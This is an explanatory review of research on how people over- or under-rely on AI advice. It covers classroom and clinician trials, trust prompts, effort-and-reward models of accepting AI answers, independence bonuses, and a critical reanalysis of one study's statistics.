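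*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop in a French middle school. Students aged 13 to 15 learned how language models generate text and why fluent answers can be wrong, then practised judging answers and improving prompts. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot, mostly GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and three of the prompts left out important information. The researchers compared 76 students who had attended the workshop with 40 who had not.

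Students from the workshop accepted 52% of the incomplete prompts, while the other students accepted 67%. When they did accept one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other students. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final answers were modestly better.

Timetables decided which classes attended the workshop, so the two groups may have differed beforehand. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test. The workshop group also accepted slightly fewer of the good prompts (74% compared with 79%). That difference could be due to chance, but so could the workshop's apparently larger effect on bad prompts than on good ones. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a general reluctance to accept prompts.

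Feeling knowledgeable about AI seems to help little. In Clerc and colleagues' study, students' questionnaire scores did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) also found no correlation between computer science students' self-reported AI literacy and their reliance. It suggests that these students may feel well informed without being able to spot unreliable answers.

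### Prompts when people rely too much

People may forget a lesson or fail to notice that it applies. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) tested prompts that appear only when someone's behaviour suggests over-reliance. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road to look for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could inspect a photo themselves or let the drone inspect it.

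The drone's inspections were right 90% of the time in good weather. After six checkpoints, a thunderstorm began and the drone's accuracy fell to 50%, while people's own accuracy stayed above 80%. An indicator on the screen showed the drone's reliability throughout. If a participant chose automatic inspection during the storm, and had also done so at at least one of the previous two checkpoints, the program gave a prompt. Different groups received a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea." A fifth group received no prompts.

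People who received no prompts inspected 15% of checkpoints themselves before the storm and 22% during it, a difference that could be due to chance. Among people who received the written message, the rate rose from 17% to 63%. The other three prompts raised it to between 37% and 42%. By the last of the 15 checkpoints in the analysis, only 7% of the written-message group still triggered the message.

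Accuracy during the storm was 72% with the written message and 60% without prompts. The differences in accuracy between the groups could be due to chance, although people with the written message scored significantly better on a measure of how well they told potholes from clear road. If everyone had inspected the photos themselves, they would have been right about 86% of the time, so even the best prompt produced less than half of the possible improvement. The results exclude 78 of the original 194 participants, who flew the drone off course and ran out of time.

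Okamura and Yamada's method can also detect under-reliance, but they did not test this. Detecting over-reliance or under-reliance requires knowing whether the person or the machine is more accurate at that moment. The experimenters could set the drone's accuracy, but a hospital or court would have to estimate the accuracy of its AI.

Detecting over-reliance on a chatbot would require different warning signs. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study by Liu and colleagues in which 77 people worked with a language model that gave plausible misinformation. Those who over-relied on it often copied whole paragraphs and didn't try to understand the task first. A program could watch for these habits, though copying a correct paragraph is sensible.

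Prompts on every case may be less useful. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested six kinds of help with 108 people answering questions about meals for diabetics. Questions prompting people to reflect on the AI's suggestion did not significantly improve accuracy, and the researchers think these questions may have reduced it. Showing the AI's confidence did improve accuracy. Only 18 people received each kind of help, so the differences between them are uncertain.

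### Doctors and chatbots

Recent trials with doctors test whether longer training prepares people to use a modern chatbot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output. In 2025, they diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

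The doctors who received some wrong advice scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. These scores are averages over all six cases, three of which included wrong advice. If the wrong advice lowered scores only on those three cases, the loss on them was about 28 points.

Twenty hours of training did not make the doctors immune to bad advice. The training may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained doctors to compare them with. The trial also compared wrong advice with correct advice, not with no advice. Some doctors who followed a wrong recommendation might have made a mistake without any advice too, and a correct recommendation would have helped them.

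Another trial in Pakistan tested whether trained doctors benefit from a chatbot. The doctors had at least ten hours of training in using ChatGPT-4o, writing prompts and evaluating its output, according to the trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar et al., 2025). *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that 58 doctors finished the trial. Those with access to the chatbot scored 71%, compared with 43% for those with only conventional resources.

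This result looks much better than that of an earlier trial with 50 doctors, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, where doctors scored 76% with a language model and 74% without one. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that AI support may help more when it comes with training. A simpler explanation is that doctors without AI did far worse in the Pakistani trial, so they had much more to gain. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to give the same chatbot to trained and untrained doctors. In the pilot in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students made better diagnoses with a chatbot, but all of them had first attended a lecture on AI's limitations, so the pilot can't show whether the lecture helped.

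More specific help did improve trained doctors' performance. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the chatbot's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and a rating supplied by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a margin of error of about six points.

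Unlike general training, the lights signaled to doctors which recommendations to doubt. They also added evidence from three more AIs, so doctors could have improved just by following the lights. In that case, doctors could come to over-rely on the lights, and a light could be green even when all four models made the same mistake.

Practice can also teach people to expect too much of an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show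 how much they contributed to the drop in accuracy. Still, showing people only a system's successes seems a poor way to introduce it.

### Does the training last?

Almost all of this evidence comes from tests soon after the training. Participants in both of Mozannar and colleagues' experiments went straight from practice to the test, and those in the first experiment could still see their written lessons. The French students took their test two days after training. Okamura and Yamada's prompts continued until the end of the flight, so we can't tell whether people would have kept inspecting the road themselves once the prompts stopped.

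Telling people how accurate a model is may affect their trust only briefly. Mozannar and colleagues (2021) cite an earlier finding that a model's stated accuracy affected people's trust, but the effect faded quickly once they saw the model in action. This fading is reasonable if experience gives people better information, but it is a problem if a short run of correct answers makes them forget a real weakness.

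Training may also fail to carry over to new kinds of cases. The question-answering test included two topics that were not in the nine practice questions. People who had practised scored 43 on the questions about these new topics that they handed to the AI, compared with 51 for familiar topics. There were few such questions, so the difference could be due to chance.

Specific rules could become harmful when the model changes. Suppose the developer of Jonas's AI fixes its problem with night photos, so that it gets 46 out of 50 right at night, as it does by day. Jonas would now get 92 photos right by always following it. If he still ignores it at night, he will get only 81. Mira, who never learned the rule and follows the AI only at night, also gets 81. Advice to check whether an answer fits the question should remain more useful after an update, but it is less specific about where to look for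 errors. Users of a chatbot that changes every few months would need general training and regular corrections to any specific rules.

### Can training cause under-reliance?

Training that makes people more suspicious of an AI can easily cause more mistakes than it prevents. Suppose someone disagrees with an AI on 40 cases, and the AI is right on 30 of them. If training makes her reject its advice ten percentage points more often, whether the advice is right or wrong, she avoids one mistake but loses three correct answers. The training helps her only if her rate of following wrong advice falls by more than three times as many percentage points as her rate of following correct advice.

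People used the AI's answer more often after both kinds of training that Mozannar and colleagues tested, which suggests that onboarding doesn't always make people more cautious. They became more accurate on the traffic-light task, but on the Wikipedia questions they relied on the AI too often when it was wrong.

The trained doctors in Pakistan seem to have relied on the AI too much in one trial and too little in the other. In the first, wrong recommendations lowered their scores. In the second, the chatbot alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who could consult it, so they probably didn't use some of its good advice. A warning to be more careful might have helped the doctors in the first trial, but it would probably have lowered scores in the second.

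## Why effort makes people accept AI answers, and what a bonus for independent judgment does

Training can teach people where an AI makes mistakes, but using that knowledge takes work. Jonas knows that his AI is unreliable at night, so he searches each night photo himself, which takes longer than accepting the AI's answer. If he earns a cent per photo and has hundreds to get through, he may decide that a few more right answers aren't worth the trouble and accept the AI's answers, even though he knows his own would be better.

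Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that this is a major cause of over-reliance. They model the argument, derive a bonus that should correct it, and test bonuses in an experiment.

### When it pays to accept a worse answer

The model builds on *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), which is a different paper from the law school admission experiment. A person either accepts the AI's answer or ignores it and solves the case herself. She gets a reward γ for a right answer and a penalty β for a wrong one. The model also subtracts λ for the time and thought she spends solving a case, whether or not she gets it right.

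| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI's answer | γ | −β |
| Solve the case alone | γ − λ | −β − λ |

Let P_AI be the chance that the AI is right and P_H the chance that she is right if she solves the case. Accepting is then worth P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β on average, which simplifies to P_AI(γ + β) − β. Solving is worth P_H(γ + β) − β − λ. She should accept if

P_AI(γ + β) − β ≥ P_H(γ + β) − β − λ

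Adding β to both sides and dividing by γ + β gives

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose Elena is right 80% of the time when she solves a case herself, and she would give up one cent to avoid the effort. She earns ten cents for a right answer and loses nothing for a wrong one. Her threshold for accepting an AI's answer is 0.80 − 0.01/0.10 = 0.70, so she should accept answers from any AI that is right at least 70% of the time. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, she expects 7.5 cents from accepting and 8 − 1 = 7 cents from solving the case herself.

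If a right answer earns her a dollar instead, the threshold rises to 0.79. She now expects 75 cents from accepting and 79 cents from solving, so she should solve the problem herself. The threshold depends only on the sum γ + β, so a penalty for a wrong answer raises it as much as an equal reward for a right one. Earning five cents for a right answer and losing five for a wrong one gives the same threshold as earning ten cents and losing nothing.

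The AI confidence at which a person accepts its answer is below her own accuracy whenever solving the case herself takes any effort, and the gap can be large. In Bansal and colleagues' main simulations, the person never makes a mistake, the effort of solving a case is valued at half the reward for a right answer, and the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward. She accepts the AI's answer whenever its confidence is at least 75%.

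### A bonus that cancels the effort cost

Raising the stakes is an expensive way to close this gap. Elena's employer would have to pay ten times as much per right answer to bring her threshold from 0.70 to 0.79. Holstein and colleagues propose an independence bonus of θ for each case she solves correctly herself. Solving is then worth P_H(γ + β + θ) − β − λ, and she should accept if

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ)/(γ + β)

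The last term disappears when θ = λ/P_H. For Elena, this bonus is 1/0.80 = 1.25 cents. She collects it on 80% of the cases she solves herself, so she earns an average of one cent per case, which equals the cost of her effort. Her threshold is now 0.80, so she accepts the AI's answer only when the AI is at least as likely to be right as she is.

The bonus has to be close to the right size, because one that is too large replaces over-reliance with under-reliance. At three cents, her threshold would be 0.80 + (0.024 − 0.01)/0.10 = 0.94, so she would reject an AI that is right 90% of the time and solve the case less accurately herself. The right size also varies by person and by case. A hard case needs a bigger bonus because it takes more effort and she is less likely to earn it, but the AI's help may also be most useful on hard cases.

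### Who knows the odds?

The model assumes that Elena knows both her own accuracy and the AI's. Bansal and colleagues explicitly assume that their user is rational, takes the AI's confidence as an accurate guide, and is equally accurate on every case she solves. Real users rarely know these accuracy figures, and mistaken beliefs about them can produce the same behaviour as effort does.

Suppose Elena's colleague Marcus is also right 80% of the time, puts the same monetary value on effort, and accepts the same AI's answers. But he thinks the AI is right 85% of the time, when it is actually right 75% of the time. If the reward rises to a dollar, Elena starts solving cases and Marcus keeps accepting. Adding an independence bonus of two cents to the original ten-cent reward would make both of them solve, because it raises the AI accuracy they require before accepting to 0.86. But Marcus, like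 Nadia, needs to know the AI's true accuracy. An experimenter who finds that a bonus reduces acceptance therefore can't conclude that effort caused people to accept.

### Checking part of the answer

Besides accepting an AI's answer blindly or starting from scratch, people can glance at the answer, test one step of it or look up a source. Suppose Elena can run a quick check that always reveals whether the AI's answer is right, and then solve only the cases it got wrong. With the 75% AI and a ten-cent reward, she expects to earn 7.5 cents per case from the answers that pass. If she is as accurate on the AI's mistakes as on other cases, solving the quarter that fail nets her 8 − 1 = 7 cents each, which adds an average of 1.75 cents per case overall. She should therefore run the check if it costs her less than 1.75 cents per case, even though accepting everything is the best choice in the simple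 model.

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, analyse a rational person who sees the AI's advice and then chooses how much more information to gather. They measure only the quality of her final decision, not the effort or money she spends gathering information. They prove that when there are only two possibilities, such as ill or healthy, advice never makes her decisions worse on average. Suppose a doctor normally orders tests until she is 90% sure whether a patient is ill. If she is less sure than that after seeing the advice, she still tests until she reaches 90%. If the advice makes her surer than that, she can stop testing and her decision will be at least as good as it would have been without the advice.

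With three or more possibilities, advice can make decisions worse. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a treatment helps severely ill patients a lot, helps low-risk patients a little and harms a third group. Without AI, the doctor pays for diagnostic information before she decides. Advice can make her confident enough to skip tests that would have given her useful information. This is the best choice for her because it saves the cost of the tests, but her decisions are worse on average. The example is theoretical and doesn't show how often real advice has this effect.

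### Is it over-reliance if the effort isn't worth it?

Elena knows that she would be right more often than the 75%-accurate AI, but she accepts its answer anyway. By the accuracy-based definition of over-reliance, she is making a mistake. Bansal and colleagues would disagree, because they count human effort as part of the team's performance. They treat accepting a slightly less accurate answer to save effort as the best decision. They also train AI systems with this behaviour in mind, giving up some overall accuracy to make the AI more reliable in the cases where people will accept its answers.

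Holstein and colleagues use almost the same equations, but they count effort only when predicting what a person will do, not when judging whether she relied on the AI too much. Leaving effort out of that judgment is reasonable if a right answer matters more to others than her pay reflects. If a right answer is worth a dollar to Elena's employer, accepting the AI's answer costs the employer five cents per case on average and saves Elena effort worth one cent. But if a right answer is worth only ten cents to anyone, solving the case herself adds half a cent of value on average and takes effort worth one cent. A bonus that makes her do it is then wasteful, even though measured over-reliance would fall.

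### Mazes worth one cent or fifty

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had already tested the idea that people weigh effort against reward, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In their five experiments, participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI. The AI was right 80% of the time, and people in pilot studies were right 83.5% of the time. Participants practised with feedback, then worked without it. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that participants followed.

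In the fourth experiment, 114 people tried large mazes, 50 squares by 50, and earned one cent per right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They followed fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer was worth 50 cents. The estimated difference was 0.93 (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46), apparently in log odds, which would make the odds of following a wrong suggestion about 2.5 times as high at one cent as at 50. Each person saw only about four wrong suggestions. The measure also ignores correct suggestions, so it can't show whether higher pay made people reject more of those too.

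This result supports the general idea better than it supports the simple model, in which people can only accept the suggestion or solve the maze alone. Under that model, solving would raise their accuracy from 80% to about 83.5%, which is worth less than two cents even at the higher rate, and few people would search a 2,500-square maze for that. But if they used the suggestion as a starting point and caught all of its mistakes, they would gain up to ten cents per maze. The higher pay probably led people to check suggestions more carefully, which the simple model does not allow.

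The other experiments varied effort instead of pay. On the hardest mazes, people followed fewer wrong suggestions when the screen highlighted the AI's path, which passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. On easier mazes, the highlighting made no measurable difference. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to check than a highlighted path, and people who got them followed more wrong suggestions. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion.

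Vasconcelos and colleagues also measured how much people would pay to avoid the effort. In the last experiment, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for solving one with an explanation as well. On medium-sized mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits, worth just under two cents, for a highlighted path than for written directions.

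The researchers had earlier preregistered two studies of similar ideas using questions about Wikipedia passages. They stopped both early because the effects did not appear to be large. They think the long passages were too easy, since many participants skimmed them for key words. Effort may therefore matter less in tasks where people can find their own shortcut.

### Three ways to pay for the same images

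Holstein and colleagues tested independence bonuses on 180 online workers in the United States, in three groups of 60. The workers had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. For each image, they saw the AI's answer, its confidence on a four-level scale and any bonus on offer. They could accept the answer or classify the image themselves on a new screen, which listed the 16 categories but not the AI's answer.

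The researchers chose 30 images so that the AI was right on exactly half. The AI was right on ten that people usually found hard and wrong on ten that people usually did well on. On the last ten, people and the AI both tended to be right on five and wrong on the other five.

All three groups received a £1 base payment and could earn up to £1.80 more. The schemes differed in what they paid for a right answer.

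| Group | Right answer after accepting | Right answer after solving |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6p | 6p |
| Static bonus | 3p | 6p |
| Dynamic bonus, AI confidence below 50% | 3p | 9p |
| Dynamic bonus, AI confidence 50% or higher | 3p | 3p |

The dynamic bonus was meant to direct effort to the images the AI was most likely to get wrong. Nobody lost money for a wrong answer. The next table gives the averages that Holstein and colleagues report.

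| | Baseline | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| AI answers accepted, all images | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| AI answers accepted, AI better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| AI answers accepted, humans better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| AI answers accepted, about equal | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
| Accuracy, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy, AI better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
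| Accuracy, humans better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy, about equal | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

The static and dynamic bonuses both greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer. But on images where humans were better than the AI, the baseline group already rejected most of its answers, so there was little over-reliance left to remove. They probably did so because they could see that the AI's confidence was low. Out of ten such images, people accepted the AI's wrong answer on 2.2 in the baseline group, 1.5 with the static bonus and 1.3 with the dynamic bonus.

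The bonuses reduced acceptance much more on images where the AI was better. Out of ten such images, people accepted the AI's right answer on 7.3 in the baseline group, 3.0 with the static bonus and 5.2 with the dynamic one. For every harmful acceptance it prevented, the static bonus also prevented about six useful ones, compared with a little over two for the dynamic bonus. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that both schemes caused under-reliance.

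### Solving an image by copying the AI

On the ten images where the AI was better, accuracy rose slightly in both bonus groups, though it should have fallen if people were really ignoring good advice. The table suggests that accuracy rose because people in the bonus groups did better on the images they solved themselves. The AI was right on all ten images, so everyone who accepted its answer was right too. In the baseline group, people accepted 73.4% of the AI's answers and were right on 81.4% of the images, so they solved 26.6% themselves and got about 8% of the total right that way. They were therefore right on roughly 30% of the images they solved themselves, compared with about 77% in the static bonus group and 73% in the dynamic group.

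A few pence are very unlikely to have made people more than twice as good at recognising these images. (The percentages are rough because the researchers weighted the averages for acceptance and accuracy differently.) Many participants probably remembered the AI's answer, pressed the button to solve the image themselves, and entered the same answer on the next screen to collect the bonus. The experiment recorded these cases as independent judgments, although the participants relied on the AI completely. The drop in acceptance therefore overstates the drop in reliance.

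Holstein and colleagues measured this behaviour. As the last row of the table shows, people who chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's answer were most common in the static group. Not all of them were cheating, because the AI was right on half of the images and someone who worked honestly would often reach the same answer. Even in the baseline group, which had no bonus, the figure was 17.3%. One participant described an intermediate case, taking the bonus when they already felt fairly sure and the AI agreed.

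The model can be extended to include copying. Suppose it costs Elena κ to press the extra button and enter the AI's answer. Copying earns her more than openly accepting whenever θ × P_AI is larger than κ, which it will be for almost any bonus worth offering. She should also copy instead of doing the work if

P_AI ≥ P_H − (λ − κ)/(γ + β + θ)

With a ten-cent reward, the supposedly correct bonus of 1.25 cents and a copying cost of a tenth of a cent, she copies the AI's answer if the AI is right at least 72% of the time (0.80 − 0.9/11.25 = 0.72). Without a bonus, she accepted the AI's answer if it was right at least 70% of the time. The bonus hardly changes how often she uses the AI's answers, but her employer now pays extra for them and records them as her own work.

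An employer could prevent this by asking for her answer before showing her the AI's. But she would then have to work on every case, even those where the AI is much better than she is, and would lose most of the time the AI was supposed to save.

### The bonus was too large

The researchers set the static bonus so that someone who solved every image would earn as much as someone who always accepted the AI's answer. They assumed that solving an image takes 20 seconds, so a person could solve 15 in five minutes, get half right and earn 7.5 × 6p = 45p. Accepting all 30 AI answers would also earn 15 × 3p = 45p. They did not use the formula θ = λ/P_H because they had not measured how burdensome each participant found the effort.

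People turned out to be much faster. The static group completed 27 images on average and chose to solve most of them, which works out to at most about 14 seconds per solved image. Copying probably explains part of the speed. Someone who solved 27 images and got only half right would still earn 81p, nearly twice as much as by always accepting. On these figures, a worker who wanted to maximise earnings had good reason to press the button to solve almost every time.

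Holstein and colleagues also halved the reward for accepting a right answer from 6p to 3p in both bonus groups, to keep the maximum payment equal. In the dynamic group, solving an image with high AI confidence also paid only 3p. Under the model, this should have made people more willing than the baseline group to accept the AI's answers on those images, because halving γ doubles λ/γ. People in the dynamic group accepted 45.2% of the AI's answers on images without a bonus and 10.1% on images with one. The researchers do not report how often the baseline group accepted answers on the same two sets of images, so this prediction remains untested.

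### How firm are the results?

Holstein and colleagues report that the dynamic bonus significantly improved accuracy and the static bonus significantly reduced it. Their own figures do not support this. The effect of the dynamic bonus on accuracy was *d* = 0.087, meaning that the difference between the groups was 0.087 times as large as the typical spread between participants. For two groups of *n* people, the usual test statistic is approximately

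*t* = *d* × √(*n*/2)

With 60 people per group, this gives 0.087 × √30 ≈ 0.5, but the paper reports 5.04. Researchers normally want a value of about 2 or more before they rule out chance.

The appendix points to a likely reason. Participants completed different numbers of images, so the researchers gave more weight to those whose results were more precise. The weight for a person who completed *n* images and got a share *p* right was

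*w* = *n*/(*p*(1 − *p*))

A typical baseline participant completed 25 images and got 64% right, which gives a weight of about 109. For 60 such people, the weights total about 6,500. Using 6,500 instead of 60 in the formula for *t* gives 0.087 × √3,250 ≈ 5.0, almost exactly the reported value. The same calculation for the static bonus gives a *t* of about 5.9 in size, and the paper reports −6.01, which is negative because accuracy fell.

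The test seems to have treated the sum of the weights as the number of participants, so that 60 people counted as more than 6,000. This is an easy mistake to make with standard software. For example, the documentation for statsmodels, a Python statistics library, warns that its weighted *t*-test assumes the weights add up to the sample size. No reasonable weighting would count 120 people as 13,000, but the exact cause is uncertain because Holstein and colleagues do not name their software.

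The next table recalculates the main comparisons with the baseline group, using the reported effect sizes and 60 people per group.

| Result | *d* | Reported *t* | Recalculated *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance, static bonus | −1.59 | −133.5 | −8.7 |
| Acceptance, dynamic bonus | −1.34 | −97.1 | −7.3 |
| Acceptance where AI is better, static | −1.36 | −63.6 | −7.4 |
| Acceptance where AI is better, dynamic | −0.64 | −27.5 | −3.5 |
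| Acceptance where humans are better, static | −0.27 | −13.1 | −1.5 |
| Acceptance where humans are better, dynamic | −0.45 | −20.3 | −2.4 |
| Accuracy, static bonus | −0.10 | −6.0 | −0.6 |
| Accuracy, dynamic bonus | 0.09 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy where humans are better, dynamic | 0.25 | 9.7 | 1.4 |

The overall fall in acceptance is far too large to be due to chance. So is the fall on images where the AI was better, which is the under-reliance the researchers wanted to avoid. The reduction in over-reliance is probably real for the dynamic bonus but could easily be due to chance for the static one. The differences in overall accuracy could also be due to chance, as could the dynamic group's gain of 7.4 percentage points on images where humans were better, which Holstein and colleagues consider one of their most important findings.

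The weights also distort the averages. With the static bonus, the reported acceptance rate for all images (13.0%) is lower than the rate for any of the three kinds of image (17.7%, 29.7% and 15.4%). This is impossible for an ordinary average. The formula for acceptance gives the most weight to people who almost always or almost never accepted. Someone who accepted one answer out of 27 has about seven times the weight of someone who accepted half, although the researchers capped the most extreme weights. Averaging the three kinds of image equally gives acceptance rates of about 48% in the baseline group, 21% with the static bonus and 33% with the dynamic bonus.

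Doing the same for accuracy gives 64.2%, 64.1% and 68.1%, so the dynamic bonus may have helped by more than the reported one point. But the margin of error for a difference between two groups is about four points, so even this larger gain would be borderline. Reanalyzing the individual results could settle how large the difference was in this sample, but establishing whether the bonus works would require a bigger experiment.

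Holstein and colleagues also argue that the dynamic bonus helped by directing effort to the right images, because accuracy rose significantly on images with a bonus but not on the others. But the gains were nearly the same, at 1.3 points on images with a bonus and 1.0 points on those without one.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how much people got done. Multiplying the reported accuracy by the number of images completed gives about 16.3 right answers per person in the baseline group, 17.0 with the static bonus and 15.4 with the dynamic bonus. The dynamic group also rated the task 0.4 points more mentally demanding than the baseline group, whose average rating was 4.2. An employer with a fixed number of cases might accept slower work in return for fewer mistakes, but this experiment doesn't establish that people would make fewer.

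### Rewards for looking independent

Workers may have reasons to avoid an AI's answers even without a bonus for independent judgment. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations. A possible contract extension depended on feedback from a human resources evaluator. Workers followed the recommendations less often when the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, and they performed worse as a result.

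In terms of the model, these workers seem to have expected a reward for independence, or a penalty for lacking it, that was larger than the effort of working alone. Adding an independence bonus in such a workplace could make the under-reliance worse, so it would be better to find out first whether workers rely on the AI too much or too little.

### Raising the penalty for mistakes

Employers can also penalise wrong answers, which increases β and so reduces the effect of effort without rewarding independence. Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) registered a trial of this with a planned 400 participants, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*. Participants count objects in pictures, earning 25 cents for each right answer and losing 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents for each wrong one, depending on their group. The AI is right two thirds of the time,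 so following it earns money on average even with the largest penalty.

Each participant completes one set of 30 tasks with access to the AI and one without, in random order. They then state how much they would pay to use the AI on a third set. Participants also estimate the AI's accuracy and their own, which should help to separate people like Elena from people like Marcus. The program records separately whether someone looks at a recommendation and whether they use a button to enter it as their answer.

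The effort model predicts only small differences in acceptance between the groups. If avoiding the effort of solving a task is worth two cents to someone, she should accept answers from an AI that is up to 5.3 percentage points less accurate than she is when the penalty is smallest, and up to 3.2 points less accurate when it is largest. Much larger differences would suggest that people dislike losing money more than they like earning it, or that the penalty makes them work harder, which makes them more accurate. The trial was due to finish on October 7, 2026, but its registry entry has no results yet.

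## What paying for accuracy does to reliance

People paid for accuracy earn the same for a right answer whether it came from them or the AI. The pay should therefore lead them to follow the AI more if it is more accurate than they are, and less if it is less accurate.

The effort model predicts only the second half of this. In that model, higher rewards can only make people accept fewer AI answers, because the one thing that competes with money is the effort that accepting saves. But people may also have reasons to resist an AI. Some like to decide for themselves, and some dislike taking advice from a machine. Suppose that keeping her own answer is worth π to someone, accepting the AI's answer saves her effort worth λ, and a right answer pays *b*. If the AI is right with chance *q* and she is right with chance *s*, she should accept if

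*b*(*q* − *s*) + λ ≥ π

or, rearranged,

*q* ≥ *s* + (π − λ)/*b*

Leo is right 60% of the time. He would give up three cents to keep his own answer, but accepting the AI's answer saves him one cent's worth of effort. At ten cents per right answer, he accepts the AI's answer only if the AI is right at least 80% of the time. At a dollar, that threshold falls to 62%. Elena has no attachment to her own answers, and the same raise increases her threshold from 70% to 79%. Higher pay brings both of them closer to deciding on accuracy alone, so it should raise reliance among people who resist the AI and lower it among people who accept its answers to save effort.

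Like the effort model, this assumes that people know how accurate they and the AI are. In practice, people who earn more for a right answer may overestimate how much their extra work helps.

### Trying to beat a good rule

The oldest experiments seem to contradict the prediction. In the honours-roll experiment, most people tried to beat a 70% accurate rule and did worse. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) also found that paying people for accuracy made them use the rule less. Ashton (1990) reported a similar result in accounting decisions. Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, in *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, call this a paradox and suggest that payment encouraged people to make unproductive effort instead of relying on the algorithm.

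Trying harder may not help here. Suppose the rule is right 70% of the time, and someone judging 100 students overrides it on 30 of them with no real insight into where it fails. She gets 49 of the other 70 right but only 9 of the 30 she overrides, for a total of 58 instead of the 70 she would get by always following the rule. To break even, she would have to override it only in cases where it is wrong half the time. Caring more about her score may lead her to look harder for such cases and to think she has found more of them.

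### Pricing apartments in Vienna

A much larger experiment found the opposite. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2026) asked 1,489 people to estimate the nightly price of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna from a photo, a description, review scores and a map. About a third worked without advice. The others made an estimate, saw one from an algorithm trained on thousands of Vienna listings, and could then revise their own. Some participants received a flat fee, some earned more for more accurate estimates, and some competed in a tournament.

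The table shows how much each kind of pay raised the weight of advice compared with the flat fee, among people who read an ordinary description of the algorithm.

| | First apartment | Apartments 2 to 5 | Apartments 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance pay | +0.14 | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| Tournament | +0.05 | +0.06 | +0.07 |

Only the tournament's effect on the first apartment could easily be due to chance. The effect of performance pay shrank after the first apartment but then held steady.

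Participants were right to rely on the algorithm more. When Greiner and colleagues predicted the true prices from both estimates, the best combination put about 94% of the weight on the algorithm's estimate and about 6% on the participant's own. Few participants could have done better by trusting their own sense of the market.

Participants with performance pay also worked longer, by about seven seconds per apartment among those who received advice. More than six of those seconds went to their first estimate, before they saw the algorithm's. The extra time did not measurably improve these first estimates, except perhaps among people with performance pay who read a different description of the algorithm. So performance pay produced the unproductive effort that worried the earlier researchers, but people still gave the algorithm more weight afterwards.

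The benefit for accuracy was small. According to the early abstract, incentives improved performance with and without advice, but in the later analysis most of the improvements in final estimates were too small to distinguish from chance. Access to the algorithm reduced errors many times more than either kind of pay did. When Greiner and colleagues simulated everyone in a group giving the advice that group's average weight, performance pay did reduce errors, which suggests that large differences between people made a modest gain hard to detect.

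### Adding experts to the description

Some participants read that the algorithm also drew on the advice of five people experienced in pricing Airbnb apartments in Vienna. In the 2024 working paper, Greiner and colleagues report that this description made people use the advice more, especially if they received a flat fee. With a flat fee, the description raised the weight of advice by 0.09 on the first apartment and 0.05 on the last five, compared with changes of −0.02 and +0.01 with performance pay. The difference between the two pay schemes was statistically clear only on the first apartment.

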